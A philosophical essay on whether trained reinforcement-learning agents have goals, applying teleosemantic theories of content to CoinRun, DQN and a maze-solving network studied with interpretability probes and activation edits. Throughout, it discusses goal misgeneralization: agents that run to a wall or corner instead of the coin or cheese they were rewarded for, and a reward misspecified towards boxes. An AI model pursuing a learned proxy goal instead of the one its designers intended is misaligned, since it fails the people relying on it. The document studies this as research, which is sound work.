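Neander (2017) answers in *A Mark of the Mental* that the relevant function belongs to the system that produces the state, and that a system can have the function of being caused by one thing to do another. Martinez, in a review of the book, gives the example of melatonin, which makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better if they produce melatonin when the light dims than when it brightens or at random. Selection can therefore favour a mechanism that responds to dim light by producing melatonin, and the mechanism then has what Neander calls a response function.

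Martinez accepts that such functions exist but points out that Millikan had already described them, using the chameleon's skin as her example. Martinez adds that a mechanism's function does not automatically pass to its product. The mechanism may have the function of making melatonin at night, but the melatonin's function is to cause sleep, not to carry information about the time. This seems correct, and it means the two sides can agree about which functions a producer and a consumer have while disagreeing about which of those functions fixes content.

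Neander's definition covers what she calls sensory-perceptual representations, the states that vision and the other senses produce. Suppose that $R$ is such a state and $S$ is the system that produces it. Let $C$ be a candidate for its content, and let $P$ be something more proximal on the causal chain that runs from $C$ to $R$. Then $R$ has the content that $C$ is present, and not that $P$ is present, if:

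1. selection favoured $S$ for producing $R$ in response to $C$; and
2. where selection favoured $S$ for responding in this way to $P$ as well as to $C$, it favoured the response to $P$ as a means of responding to $C$, and not the other way round.

The second clause is there because every distal cause works through proximal ones. A cow can affect the visual system only through the light it reflects, so a system selected for responding to cows must also have been selected for responding to cow-shaped patterns of light. But it responds to the light in order to respond to the cow, not the reverse. The clause therefore makes the cow the content, though critics have questioned whether it always gives the right result.

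The first clause implies the causal sensitivity requirement. Selection can favour a disposition only if some earlier systems had it, so no system can have been selected for responding to a property that never affected it. Neander's fuller statement of the clause explicitly requires the system to respond to things of kind $C$ because they are $C$.

The requirement also deals with some artificial contents that worry philosophers. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2040, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green thing an animal's ancestors saw was also grue, so a theory of content has to explain why the animal's colour vision represents green rather than grue. Neander answers that responding to grue as such would require the visual system to change its pattern of response in 2040. A system that doesn't track the date has no disposition to do that.

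Neander's theory also covers systems that represent a range of values. Some detectors produce states whose similarities and differences mirror those among the things they respond to. Similar shades of blue, for example, might produce similar inner states. If a system has the function of producing such inner analogues, it can represent a shade that none of its ancestors encountered. Millikan's mapping rules similarly explain how unfamiliar bee dances can have content.

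Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, doubt that this is enough to make the new contents definite. They imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Selection has tied the first to no acceleration, the second to anything up to 1 m/s², and the fifth to anything above 5 m/s². The third and fourth never occurred during selection. Their place in the series suggests that they stand for values in between, but nothing determines where one ends and the other begins, because Neander allows the inner series to stretch or compress the outer one. This could be a problem for networks too, since in a new environment they may enter states that rarely or never occurred in training.

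### What the frog's state means

On Neander's theory, the frog's state means that something small, dark and moving is present. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement, and selection favoured those responses. Selection cannot have favoured a response to nutritional value, because nothing in a frog's eye or brain was ever sensitive to it at a distance. It favoured the response to small, dark, moving things because they were usually nutritious, but their being nutritious is not part of the content.

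The same reasoning solves the problems that infected flies and watching crows raised for Millikan's account. No frog's visual system ever responded differently to infected and uninfected flies, so freedom from infection can't be part of what the state represents.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Pietroski sharpens the contrast with Millikan. He imagined the kimu, a colour-blind species in which a mutation gives some members a brain state, B, that red things cause. These kimu enjoy B, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it takes the kimu out of their way. Millikan accepts that on her theory B represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, though Pietroski points out that the kimu would hurry towards a crowd of snorf if someone planted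 a red flag among them. On Neander's theory B represents red, because nothing in the kimu is sensitive to snorf or to their absence.

If a frog's state means "small, dark, moving thing", then a frog that snaps at a lead pellet is not making a perceptual mistake. Its visual system has worked properly, even though pellets will leave it hungry and harm it. Error is rarer on this account but still possible, although early discussions of the frog often assumed it would be ruled out. The state would be false if something large and looming set it off. Toads with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and their own legs. A scientist could also produce the state with an electrode. And people misrepresent colours in contrast illusions, where a patch looks red because of what surrounds it. In each case, the state occurs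 without the kind of cause that the system has the function of responding to.

### The content that sciences of perception need

Neander argues that contents like "small, dark, moving thing" are the ones scientists need when they explain how perception works. She relies on this argument rather than on intuitions about frogs, which are weak evidence. Her main example is the toad, whose prey-catching behaviour neuroscientists have studied closely.

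Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, summarises the circuit. Three kinds of cell in the toad's retina feed two groups of cells deeper in the brain. One group excites cells called T5.2, and the other inhibits them. The balance of excitation and inhibition makes the T5.2 cells fire when something worm-shaped comes into view, and their firing triggers the toad's prey-catching movements. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads and is not part of their diet, but it makes the cells fire because it is worm-shaped.

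An explanation of this circuit has to show how it gets from patterns on the retina to a response to worm-like shapes. Saying that the cells represent worm-like shapes, rather than prey, fits that explanation, because being prey plays no part in the processing and the circuit treats the bad-tasting worm like any other. Mendelovici and Bourget identify two principles behind this argument: perceptual states must normally be causally sensitive to what they represent, and the brain must be able to extract visual content from what is on the retina.

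The argument is good for visual processing, but it is less clear that a content should explain only processing. Collier, drawing on the philosopher Carolyn Price, argues that we also use contents to explain why behaviour is appropriate. Lunging at something makes sense for a toad if it is prey, and a worm-like shape is worth lunging at only because it usually belongs to prey. Scientists use both descriptions. Martinez notes that the 1959 study of the frog's eye by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues describes "a system for detecting an accessible bug".

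Collier proposes that the cells have both contents. On this version of informational teleosemantics, a state represents whatever it has the function of correlating with, whether or not that thing causes it, so T5.2 firing represents both a worm-like shape and prey. Neander's causal version yields only one content, which she considers an advantage. Collier replies that the two contents help explain different things, since one helps explain how the circuit works and the other helps explain why it has the sensitivities it does.

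This difference matters when an agent enters a new environment. If we know what a detector responds to, we can predict which objects will trigger the behaviour, including objects that do the agent no good. What the detector's response was usually correlated with in the past explains why the agent has the detector, but it is a poor guide to what happens when that correlation no longer holds.

Neander also argues that cognitive science attributes information-processing functions to the brain, and that this supports informational teleosemantics as a theory of representation. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that such functions could exist without being enough for representation, and that representation could arise in other ways. Ward reports a related worry from the philosopher William Ramsey that the immune system responds reliably to infections, but we don't say that it represents them. Requiring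 a selected function does not obviously help, because the immune system surely has the function of responding to infections. Neander's definition is therefore most secure as an account of what perceptual states represent, assuming that they represent something.

### Objections about causation

Several critics think the causal sensitivity requirement relies too heavily on causation. Green (2017), in *Psychosemantics and the Rich/Thin Debate*, considers the perception of movement. When we watch a ball roll past, we seem to see one thing travel through neighbouring parts of space. Green argues that, on Neander's version of the requirement, the visual state would represent only that something is in one place, then that something is in the next, and so on. If Green is right, the objection may also apply to Neander's favourite example, the frog, since the content she attributes to its perception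 includes "moving".

Todd Ganson objects that perception often tracks things that do not cause it. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, for example, but the storm doesn't make it fall, since low pressure produces both. In *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception*, Ganson (2020) argues that successful perception frequently depends on such common-cause correlations. One of his cases is the perception of distance, which relies partly on visual cues that correlate with an object's distance but aren't caused by it. Perceptual states do seem to represent distance, and Neander's theory has trouble explaining how. Ganson agrees that perception can't rest on accidental correlations, but thinks that lawful ones are enough.

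This objection bears on CoinRun, where the coin and the wall beside it had a common cause, the program that built the levels, but neither caused the other. A unit that responded only to the wall could not represent the coin on Neander's theory, but it might on a theory that allows correlation through a common cause to fix content.

Martinez also objects that Neander's contents can be no more definite than the facts about which property caused the response, and that those facts can depend on the context in which we ask. In some contexts it is natural to say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs, and does so by responding to how they look. If it is correct to say that bugs cause the response, Neander's account seems to allow "bug" as a content after all. Neander can reply that the look makes the difference, since a lifelike dummy has the same effect as a bug. This reply is sensible,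 but it ties content to what the system can tell apart, which may push content back towards the light that reaches the retina.

Mendelovici and Bourget also ask about states that are reliably wrong. For example, colour experience may represent simple colour properties that objects do not have, even though the visual system works properly and responds to the way surfaces reflect light. Neander's theory rules this out, because on her theory a state that has its proper cause is always accurate. They expect she would accept this consequence, and for simple detectors, at least, it is not a serious problem.

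### What is missing for goals

None of this yet assigns a goal to anything. Martinez notes that Neander deliberately leaves thoughts, beliefs and desires outside the scope of her theory, and the definition is hard to extend to them. Under the definition, a state represents the kind of thing that is supposed to cause it, but a goal is usually an outcome that hasn't happened yet. When an agent sets out for a coin, it touches the coin only after it is in the state that directs it there, so the touching can't have caused that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Ward makes the more general point that theories that treat representing something as tracking it do not carry over to directive representations, because these need not track anything.

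An informational theory could still approach goals indirectly, through the descriptive states that guide behaviour. The frog's visual state responds to small, dark, moving things and directs the tongue at whatever triggered it. We naturally say that the frog is trying to catch a small, dark, moving thing. In the same way, we might identify the bird's goal with the red pellets that its recruited state has the function of indicating.

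This needs a qualification, because agents also detect things in order to avoid them. The CoinRun agent jumps over monsters, so some of its states probably have the function of responding to monsters, and those states steer it. Monsters are not its goal. The rule therefore has to concern states that steer an agent towards what they detect:

- The detector rule: if a state steers an agent towards the things that set it off, the agent's goal is to reach things of kind $C$, where $C$ is what the mechanism that produces the state was selected to respond to.

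Neither Neander nor Dretske states this rule. It adds a direction of movement to their accounts of descriptive content, and that direction comes from what the state does, not from what it indicates. So even this account of goals, the most informational one, depends partly on how the agent uses the state.

### Dretske on desire

Dretske handles desire separately, in the chapter of *Explaining Behavior* on motivation. On a common reading of the chapter, the object of a basic desire is whatever the organism finds reinforcing while it has that desire. A result reinforces a piece of behaviour if it makes the organism more likely to behave that way again in similar circumstances. Food reinforces the behaviour of a hungry bird but does little to that of a bird that has just eaten. Hunger is the inner state that accounts for this difference, and it is a desire for food because food is what it makes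 reinforcing. Together, the hunger and the visual state that indicates pellets cause the bird to peck. (Not everyone puts the emphasis on reinforcement. Some philosophers group Dretske with those who think that a desire is essentially a disposition to act.)

This gives a different rule:

- The reinforcement rule: an agent's goal is whatever outcome the agent is disposed to be reinforced by.

A more recent theory, in Tan's *Can machines have desires?*, starts from a similar idea. It follows the philosopher Timothy Schroeder in holding that to desire something is to treat it as a reward. An agent treats an outcome as a reward if representing that outcome produces a learning signal in the agent, such as the dopamine that certain brain cells release when an animal gets food. Desire doesn't require pleasure on this account. Tan cites an experiment in which heroin users in hospital pressed a lever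 three thousand times for a dose of morphine so small that they rated it worthless. Tan concludes that some reinforcement-learning systems can plausibly have desires.

Schroeder's version is stricter than the reinforcement rule because it requires the agent to represent the outcome and this representation to produce the learning signal. In CoinRun, the game's code issues the reward, so training updates the network whether or not anything in it represents the coin.

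Dretske's account may also be unable to explain goals that take many steps to reach. *Explaining Behavior* offers an explanation of single pieces of behaviour, such as a peck. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that, even if this explanation succeeds, it has trouble with long sequences whose parts make sense only as contributions to an end. A run through a CoinRun level is such a sequence. Reinforcement from the coin may make each jump more likely, but that alone doesn't make the jumps parts of a single attempt to get the coin.

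### Why the two rules can disagree

The detector rule and the reinforcement rule assign the bird different goals. Its visual state has the function of indicating red pellets, so according to the detector rule its goal is to get red pellets. Tasty food reinforces its pecking, so according to the reinforcement rule its goal is tasty food. If a keeper makes the red pellets tasteless and puts out tasty green ones, the bird will at first keep pecking at the red ones, which fits the detector rule better. After enough tasteless pellets it will stop, and if it happens to try a green one it will soon come to prefer those, which fits the reinforcement rule better.

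The two contents do not conflict in Dretske's own theory because they belong to different states. The bird believes that red pellets are there and wants something tasty. On this view, using the detector rule to identify a goal confuses the content of a belief with the content of a desire, so a follower of Dretske should prefer the reinforcement rule. The detector rule is for people who have a theory of perception like Neander's but no corresponding theory of desire, or for agents too simple to have separate desires.

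The disagreement would also arise for the CoinRun agent. Suppose training shaped its steering states to respond to the far wall. According to the detector rule, its goal would then be to reach the wall. But touching the coin strengthened its behaviour throughout training, so according to the reinforcement rule, its goal during training was the coin, or perhaps the reward the coin produced, even if nothing in the network ever responded to coins.

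### A network whose weights no longer change

Engineers usually freeze a network's weights after training. In the test levels, the agent ran past coins and sometimes into them, but neither event changed its later behavior. If a goal is whatever an agent is disposed to be reinforced by, then this agent has no goals once its weights are frozen, because nothing can reinforce it.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because freezing the weights makes no immediate difference to what the agent does. An animal case also counts against it. Tan describes an experiment in which sounds paired with stimulation of the dopamine system reshaped the hearing areas of rats' brains, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors in those areas. If a drug could block all reward learning in a thirsty person while leaving everything else as it was, the person would presumably still want water.

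If a defender of the reinforcement rule defined an agent's goal as whatever reinforced it during training, every network that went through the same training would have the same goal. Even a network with random weights at the first step would have it, since touching the coin would have reinforced that network's behaviour too. The rule would then describe the training setup without explaining how one trained agent differs from another.

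Another option is to ask what would reinforce the agent if training resumed, but this question has no single answer. Engineers could restart training with a reward for touching the coin or for avoiding it, and the same network could equally be trained with either. The mechanisms that determine what reinforces an animal are part of the animal, whereas in CoinRun a few lines of code outside the network determine what is reinforcing. The network also has no inner state like hunger that would make coins reinforcing at some times and not at others.

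It might be better to attribute the goal to the larger system of the network, the reward calculation and the procedure that updates the weights, because that system is disposed to be reinforced by coins. But it stops operating when training stops, and only one part of it, the network, runs to the wall afterwards.

The detector rule does not have this problem, because it depends on what past selection favoured, and a mechanism keeps its etiological function when selection ends. The reinforcement rule could still apply to agents that keep learning after their weights stop changing, by remembering what has worked so far in an episode. Such an agent would have to adjust its behaviour to the reward it gets, not just receive the reward as an input. The agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment received the reward as an input but kept following the wrong partner.

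## Whether functions come from training or from designers' intentions

Most of the rules for goals so far depend on functions, and we have assumed that training can supply them. Some philosophers hold that learning from feedback creates functions much as natural selection does. Others see a trained network as an artefact, like a hammer, whose functions come from the people who design and use it. The choice matters for CoinRun because its designers cared about the coin and not the far wall, while training never separated the two.

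### Functions from feedback

The simplest proposal would be that a thing has the function of doing whatever explains why it persists. This is too generous. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids such cases by listing the processes that count. On his definition, producing an outcome $F$ is a "stabilised function" of a system $S$ if one of these has systematically stabilised it:

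- evolution, because $F$ contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produced it;
- learning, because $F$ contributed through learning to $S$'s disposition to produce it;
- survival, where $S$ is an organism and $F$ contributed directly to keeping it alive.

A policy network isn't an organism and has no offspring, so any functions it has would have to come from learning. Shea gives an example that suggests they can, using a machine that is in effect a policy with one adjustable number. The machine moves along a line to whatever place an internal register specifies. The register changes at random from time to time, but if the machine reaches a power source and recharges, the current setting becomes fixed. From then on, the machine goes to the power source because going there once recharged it and fixed the setting, and getting there has become its function.

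On this view, learned functions need not serve any evolutionary purpose. A rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its brain's reward centres acquires a new function, even though the stimulation doesn't help it survive or reproduce. We also don't have to explain why an outcome is reinforcing. We can explain the CoinRun agent's dispositions by the coins it touched without asking why anyone attached a reward to coins.

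According to Millikan, learned behaviour inherits its functions from the mechanism that did the learning. Shea thinks this account works well for face recognition. Infants have a mechanism that plausibly evolved to keep track of individuals by their faces, so an infant's newly learned ability to recognise a particular person has the function of tracking that person. The account works less well for classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that certain things go together. The conditioning mechanism evolved to pick up any useful pattern, so a new association inherits only the function of tracking something useful. Policy-gradient training is at least as general, since it works with any reward. The algorithm alone could give a network at most the function of getting reward. Any more specific function has to come from the feedback in a particular game.

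For a function to help fix content, Shea also requires the system to produce the outcome robustly, from a range of starting points and despite disturbances. In training, the CoinRun agent reached both the coin and the end of the level across many different layouts. It stopped reaching the coin robustly when the coin was moved, but Shea allows a system to keep a function it can no longer perform.

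### Selection without reproduction

Butlin compares natural selection with learning in five parts, which apply to CoinRun as follows:

| Element | Natural selection | Training in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population whose members have various traits | One network with adjustable weights |
| Environment | The habitat | The game |
| Input | The conditions that a new generation faces | The image on the screen |
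| Output | What the organisms' traits do | The agent's moves |
| Feedback | Numbers of offspring, which make traits more or less common | Reward and the next image, which determine how the weights change |

In both cases, past effects explain why a feature is there now. Butlin adds that every real learning process has a function, from evolution or from design. This makes it more reasonable to attribute functions to what learning produces than to a hose leak, which doesn't come from a process with a function.

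The comparison is weakest in its first row. Natural selection works on many organisms, some of which leave more descendants than others. Gradient descent takes a single set of weights and changes it. The weights don't reproduce, and the exact values after an update have usually never existed before. They are there because a calculation indicated that a small step in their direction would help, not because an earlier network with those values did well. (Developers who train several networks and keep the best one do select among variants, but that accounts for little of what a network learns.)

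This is a serious problem for theories that tie functions to reproduction, including the half of Millikan's definition on which a thing has a function because it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, and any reading of Neander on which "selection" means natural selection. The philosopher Justin Garson has a broader theory, on which a trait's function is an effect that led to its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Things that merely outlast their rivals can therefore have functions. His main example is synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which compete as the brain develops, with only some surviving. But Garson still requires a population in which some members persist and others don't, and a single network under adjustment is not obviously a population.

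Reinforcement learning does have something like a population if we look at actions instead of weights. Suppose an agent repeatedly sees the same image and chooses one of several actions, each of which ends the episode. Each action $i$ has an adjustable preference $\theta_i$, and its probability $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If the action brings an average return of $r_i$, the policy-gradient rule changes its preference, on average, by

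$$\Delta\theta_i = \alpha\,\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$$

The replicator equation in biology has the same form. It gives the rate at which a type spreads as its share of the population times the difference between its fitness and the average. If two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and bring returns of 8 and 0, the average is 4, so the preference for the first rises by $2\alpha$ and the preference for the second falls by $2\alpha$. The agent has tried both actions, and the better one becomes more common at the other's expense, which looks like differential retention of kinds of behaviour.

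The parallel is looser in a real network, where the same weights handle every image. It also supports assigning functions to the agent's behaviour better than to its inner states, and teleosemantics is about inner states. Shea's theory can accommodate this because it assigns stabilised functions to the whole system. An inner state gets its content from correlations that help explain how the system performs those functions, so the state itself need not have been selected over alternatives.

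Other philosophers apply the idea to inner states directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that when a state helps a chatbot give true answers, it persists through further training because of the information it carries. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals selected for things like feeding and fleeing, and that it explains much less about systems selected for adequate language. Whatever its merits for chatbots, this objection has less force against the CoinRun agent. Training rewarded that agent for getting somewhere without being killed, which is fairly close to what frogs and toads have to do, although the agent did it in a simulated world.

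### Goals of whole systems

A heart has a function but no goal. Butlin argues that some training methods likewise give functions to a network's parts without giving the network a goal, while reinforcement learning gives the whole system a goal.

His example of the first kind is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was trained by supervised learning. For each training image, AlexNet assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories, and the training procedure then adjusted its weights to make the correct label, which was supplied with the image, more likely. Some pattern of activity in the network may correlate with pandas, and training would have connected this pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. That satisfies Dretske's conditions for recruiting an indicator, which Dretske thought sufficient for action, but AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything.

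Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score. Nobody gives DQN the right answer. After each action it receives any change in the score and the next screen, and its own action has helped to determine both. An action that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a screen where points are available, so DQN needs a way to give such actions credit. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate using the temporal-difference error:

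$$\delta = R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ is the action with the highest estimated value in $s'$. The first two terms give a revised estimate of the value of $a$, and $\delta$ is the difference between that estimate and the old one. Learning moves the old estimate part of the way towards the revised one.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, all estimates start at zero and each update closes half the gap. One action earns 1 point and ends the game. Another earns nothing but leads to a state where a further action earns 10 points and ends the game. The first time the system takes the longer route, its first step produces no error and its second produces an error of 10, so the estimate for the second step rises to 5. The second time, the first step produces an error of $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so its estimate rises to 2.25. This is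 more than the 1 point available from the short route, so the system now prefers the first step of the longer route, which earns nothing itself, because of the state it leads to.

Butlin thinks this sensitivity to instrumental value is what makes a system an agent. We can explain DQN's actions by their contribution to reward over a whole episode, and the whole system acts over an episode, so the goal belongs to the whole system. AlexNet's outputs have no effect on its later inputs, and its training would not register such an effect if there were one. The CoinRun agent is clearly like DQN in this respect, since Proximal Policy Optimization normally relies on errors of the same kind. On Butlin's view, it remains an agent when its weights are frozen, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), he argues that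 systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead may even act for reasons, though the CoinRun agent has no such model.

Butlin's view has the odd consequence that a copy of an agent may not be an agent. Engineers could use supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce every move of the CoinRun agent. Butlin would deny that this network is an agent, because its training compared each move with the original agent's and was never sensitive to where the moves led. Millikan's theory might give a different answer. If the engineers copied the original agent's moves because those moves got coins, the copy's dispositions could inherit the function of getting coins.

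But Butlin's goals are standards of success for a system's behaviour, set by the reward, rather than goals in the sense defined at the start. He says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. On his account, an agent that runs past the coin is failing at its own goal, whatever is going on inside it. As with the reinforcement rule, every network shaped by the same reward gets the same goal, which leaves open whether any of them represents it.

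### Functions from designers and users

People usually decide what an artefact is for by asking what its makers wanted it to do, and both Shea and Millikan allow this. Shea imagines a robot designed to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up. No feedback would have stabilised that outcome, but it is what the robot is for. He then sets design aside, because he wants to explain where content comes from and designers' intentions already have content. That is a good reason to set it aside in a general theory of the mind, but it does not show that design is irrelevant to networks, whose designers already have minds.

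On Millikan's theory, artefacts can have derived functions. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and an artefact made to carry out the intention inherits this function. If an engineer builds an agent to collect coins, the agent therefore has the derived function of collecting coins, even if it is the first of its kind and never works. The essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces a similar chain of inheritance for language models, in which gradient descent optimised the model, a person optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised the person.

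Iwan Williams's talk *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, 2026) proposes basing content in AI systems on human purposes instead of training history. An AI system has what Williams calls a deployment function to do $X$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $X$. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training task was to predict the next word.

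It is less clear how anyone's intentions could give functions to the parts of a network, because engineers do not design these parts individually and often don't know what they do. Williams reports that Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the parts have no functions derived from intentions, because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about them. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. Williams concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the plates, since this was how they contributed to the intended result. In the same way, a component of a network has the function of doing $F$ if it contributes to the system's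 deployment function by doing $F$.

The example does show that people can give a part a function without knowing about the part. But the definition has trouble with malfunction. If a component has a function only as long as it contributes to the system's purpose, it loses that function when it stops contributing, and so can't malfunction. Williams wants to allow for malfunction and misrepresentation, and could do so by appealing to what the component contributes in normal use. It is hard to define normal use without mentioning past use, though, and that would make functions depend partly on history again. In CoinRun, a part that responded to the far wall and steered the agent towards it would have contributed to getting coins on every successful training run. On the test levels it would often steer the agent away from the coin, and Williams's definition does not settle whether it is malfunctioning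 there or doing its usual job in the wrong place.

Williams's main argument against etiological functions is based on the aims of interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers usually want to know how a component helps with the task people now use the model for, and its role earlier in training may be irrelevant. This is often true when the model works, but Williams also mentions the aim of predicting failures, and for that the training history is often more useful. For example, the rewards and levels used in training help explain why the CoinRun agent ran to the wall, while people's intention that it get coins doesn't explain this.

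### The agent's goal or its purpose for us

If functions come from the designers' intentions, that supports counting the coin as the goal of the system as a whole. CoinRun also rewarded the agent for touching the coin, so the intention and the reward picked out the same event. But an intention can be more specific than any set of training levels. The designers could want the agent to reach the coin and not the wall even though the agent always found them together in training, and it is much less clear that training could give the agent a function that distinguishes them.

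However, an agent can easily acquire purposes of this kind. Langosco and colleagues used their agent to study how training can go wrong, so if use is enough for a function, running past the coin served one of the agent's purposes well. If another developer used the same network to check that levels could be finished, it would acquire the function of reaching the end, and would perform it well with no change in its weights. This is no problem for tools such as a hammer, which gains a new function when someone uses it to prop open a door, and represents nothing in either job. But a goal acquired this way would not help to explain the agent's behaviour, which is one of the main reasons for attributing goals to it.

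Etiological functions also depend on facts outside the agent. A network with the same weights as the agent but no history would have no etiological functions. The same is true of Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. On Williams's view, the network would have deployment functions as soon as someone used it.

The history of training explains why a network has the weights it has. The designers' intentions help explain this only through the rewards and levels they choose. Suppose a programmer means to reward the agent for touching coins but mistakenly writes code that rewards it for touching boxes. Training will tend to produce an agent that heads for boxes. It would be natural to say that the agent was meant to collect coins but that its own goal, if it has one, is to reach boxes.

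Researchers who say that an agent learned the wrong goal rely on a distinction between the goal its designers intended and the agent's own goal. If the designers' intentions determined the agent's own goal, no agent could have the wrong goal, and the CoinRun agent would just be bad at getting coins.

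## Whether a policy network has a producer and a consumer

Even if training can create functions, both theories require particular parts of the network to have them. Millikan's theory requires one part that makes a state and another that uses it, each fitted to the other. Neander's requires a part that training favoured for producing a state in response to some kind of thing. An animal's visible divisions, such as eyes and muscles, suggest where to look for these parts, but it is much less obvious how to divide a policy network, which is one long calculation.

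### Early layers and late layers

A network calculates in layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. We can therefore draw a line after any layer and call everything before it the producer and everything after it the consumer. Let $h = f_\phi(o)$ be the activity at the line when the observation is $o$, where $\phi$ stands for the weights before the line. The later layers, with weights $\psi$, turn $h$ into a probability $g_\psi(a \mid h)$ for each action $a$. The policy-gradient rule then changes the early weights in a direction given by

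$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi(a \mid o) = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_h \log g_\psi(a \mid h)$$

The last factor measures how the later layers would respond to a small change in $h$, so every change to the early weights depends on how the later layers currently use the activity they receive. Changes to the later weights, in turn, depend on what the early layers send. Training therefore fits the two sets of layers closely to each other, as Millikan requires of a producer and a consumer.

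The argument for treating earlier layers as a producer and later layers as a consumer is too permissive, because it works at every boundary between layers. A network with fifteen layers has fourteen such boundaries. To single out one, we would need to find a set of alternative states there that vary with some feature of the game, and later layers that act differently depending on which state occurs.

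On Neander's theory, the early layers as a whole are too broad to be a detector of any particular thing, because they respond to everything on the screen. Many image-processing networks have smaller parts called channels, which are better candidates. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, and the network calculates all of them with the same filter. A channel could be active wherever there is a coin. It could still count as a detector even though it shares its earlier layers with other channels, just as the toad's worm-detecting cells share a retina with the rest of its visual system.

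### Encoded or used

A channel that is active wherever there is a coin might still make no difference to what the agent does. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions about an inner state: whether it carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could use, and whether they actually use it. Researchers often study the format with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a feature off the network's activity. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the feature, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

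Millikan's theory requires use, since a state that nothing uses has no consumer. Informational theories also need more than encoding, because training can favour a response only through its effects. If a channel's response to coins never affected anything else in the network, training can't have favoured it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) similarly argues that correlations alone do not determine what a network represents, and that researchers need to establish what its states do.

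A decoded state can match an agent's behaviour well even if the agent doesn't use it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a grid towards a goal square. Their probes recovered a rough map from the model's activity, including the goal's location, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. We would expect this fit if the map guided the moves, but also if the map and the moves both depended on the description of the grid and the map had no effect on the moves. So the successful probes are not yet evidence that the map directs the model to the goal.

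### The maze network

Evidence of use does exist for an agent closely related to the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent often went to the corner anyway. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the inside of one of these networks, which has about 3.5 million weights and was trained with cheese only in the top-right five-by-five region.

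They first checked the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The agent thus seemed to go for either the cheese or the corner, depending partly on how close the cheese was.

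*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identifies 11 channels, out of 128 at a layer about halfway through the network, that are active at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network uses them, the paper runs it on one maze while overwriting these channels with their values from another. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. So the channels affect the agent mainly through what they encode about the cheese's location, though something else in them also has an effect.

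Manually setting one number in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage, often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze. This did not work everywhere, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in other ways.

This is good evidence for a producer and a consumer in Millikan's sense. The earlier layers make a state that varies with the cheese's location, the later layers use that state to guide the agent, and training shaped them together. Each position in the channel's grid corresponds to a place in the maze, which provides a natural mapping rule. Most of these places never held cheese during training, but a bee's dance can likewise direct other bees to a place that no earlier dance picked out. The state also does fairly well on Ward's test, because reaching the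 marked place takes different moves in different mazes, so the state is not tied to one movement.

This activity resembles the hen's food call more than a separate desire, because it seems both to describe cheese as being at a place and to direct the agent there. A further result from Mini and colleagues supports this. They recorded how the activity changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it could not see it. Adding the same change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese. We would expect this result if the activity indicates where the cheese is, but not if it sets how strongly the agent wants cheese.

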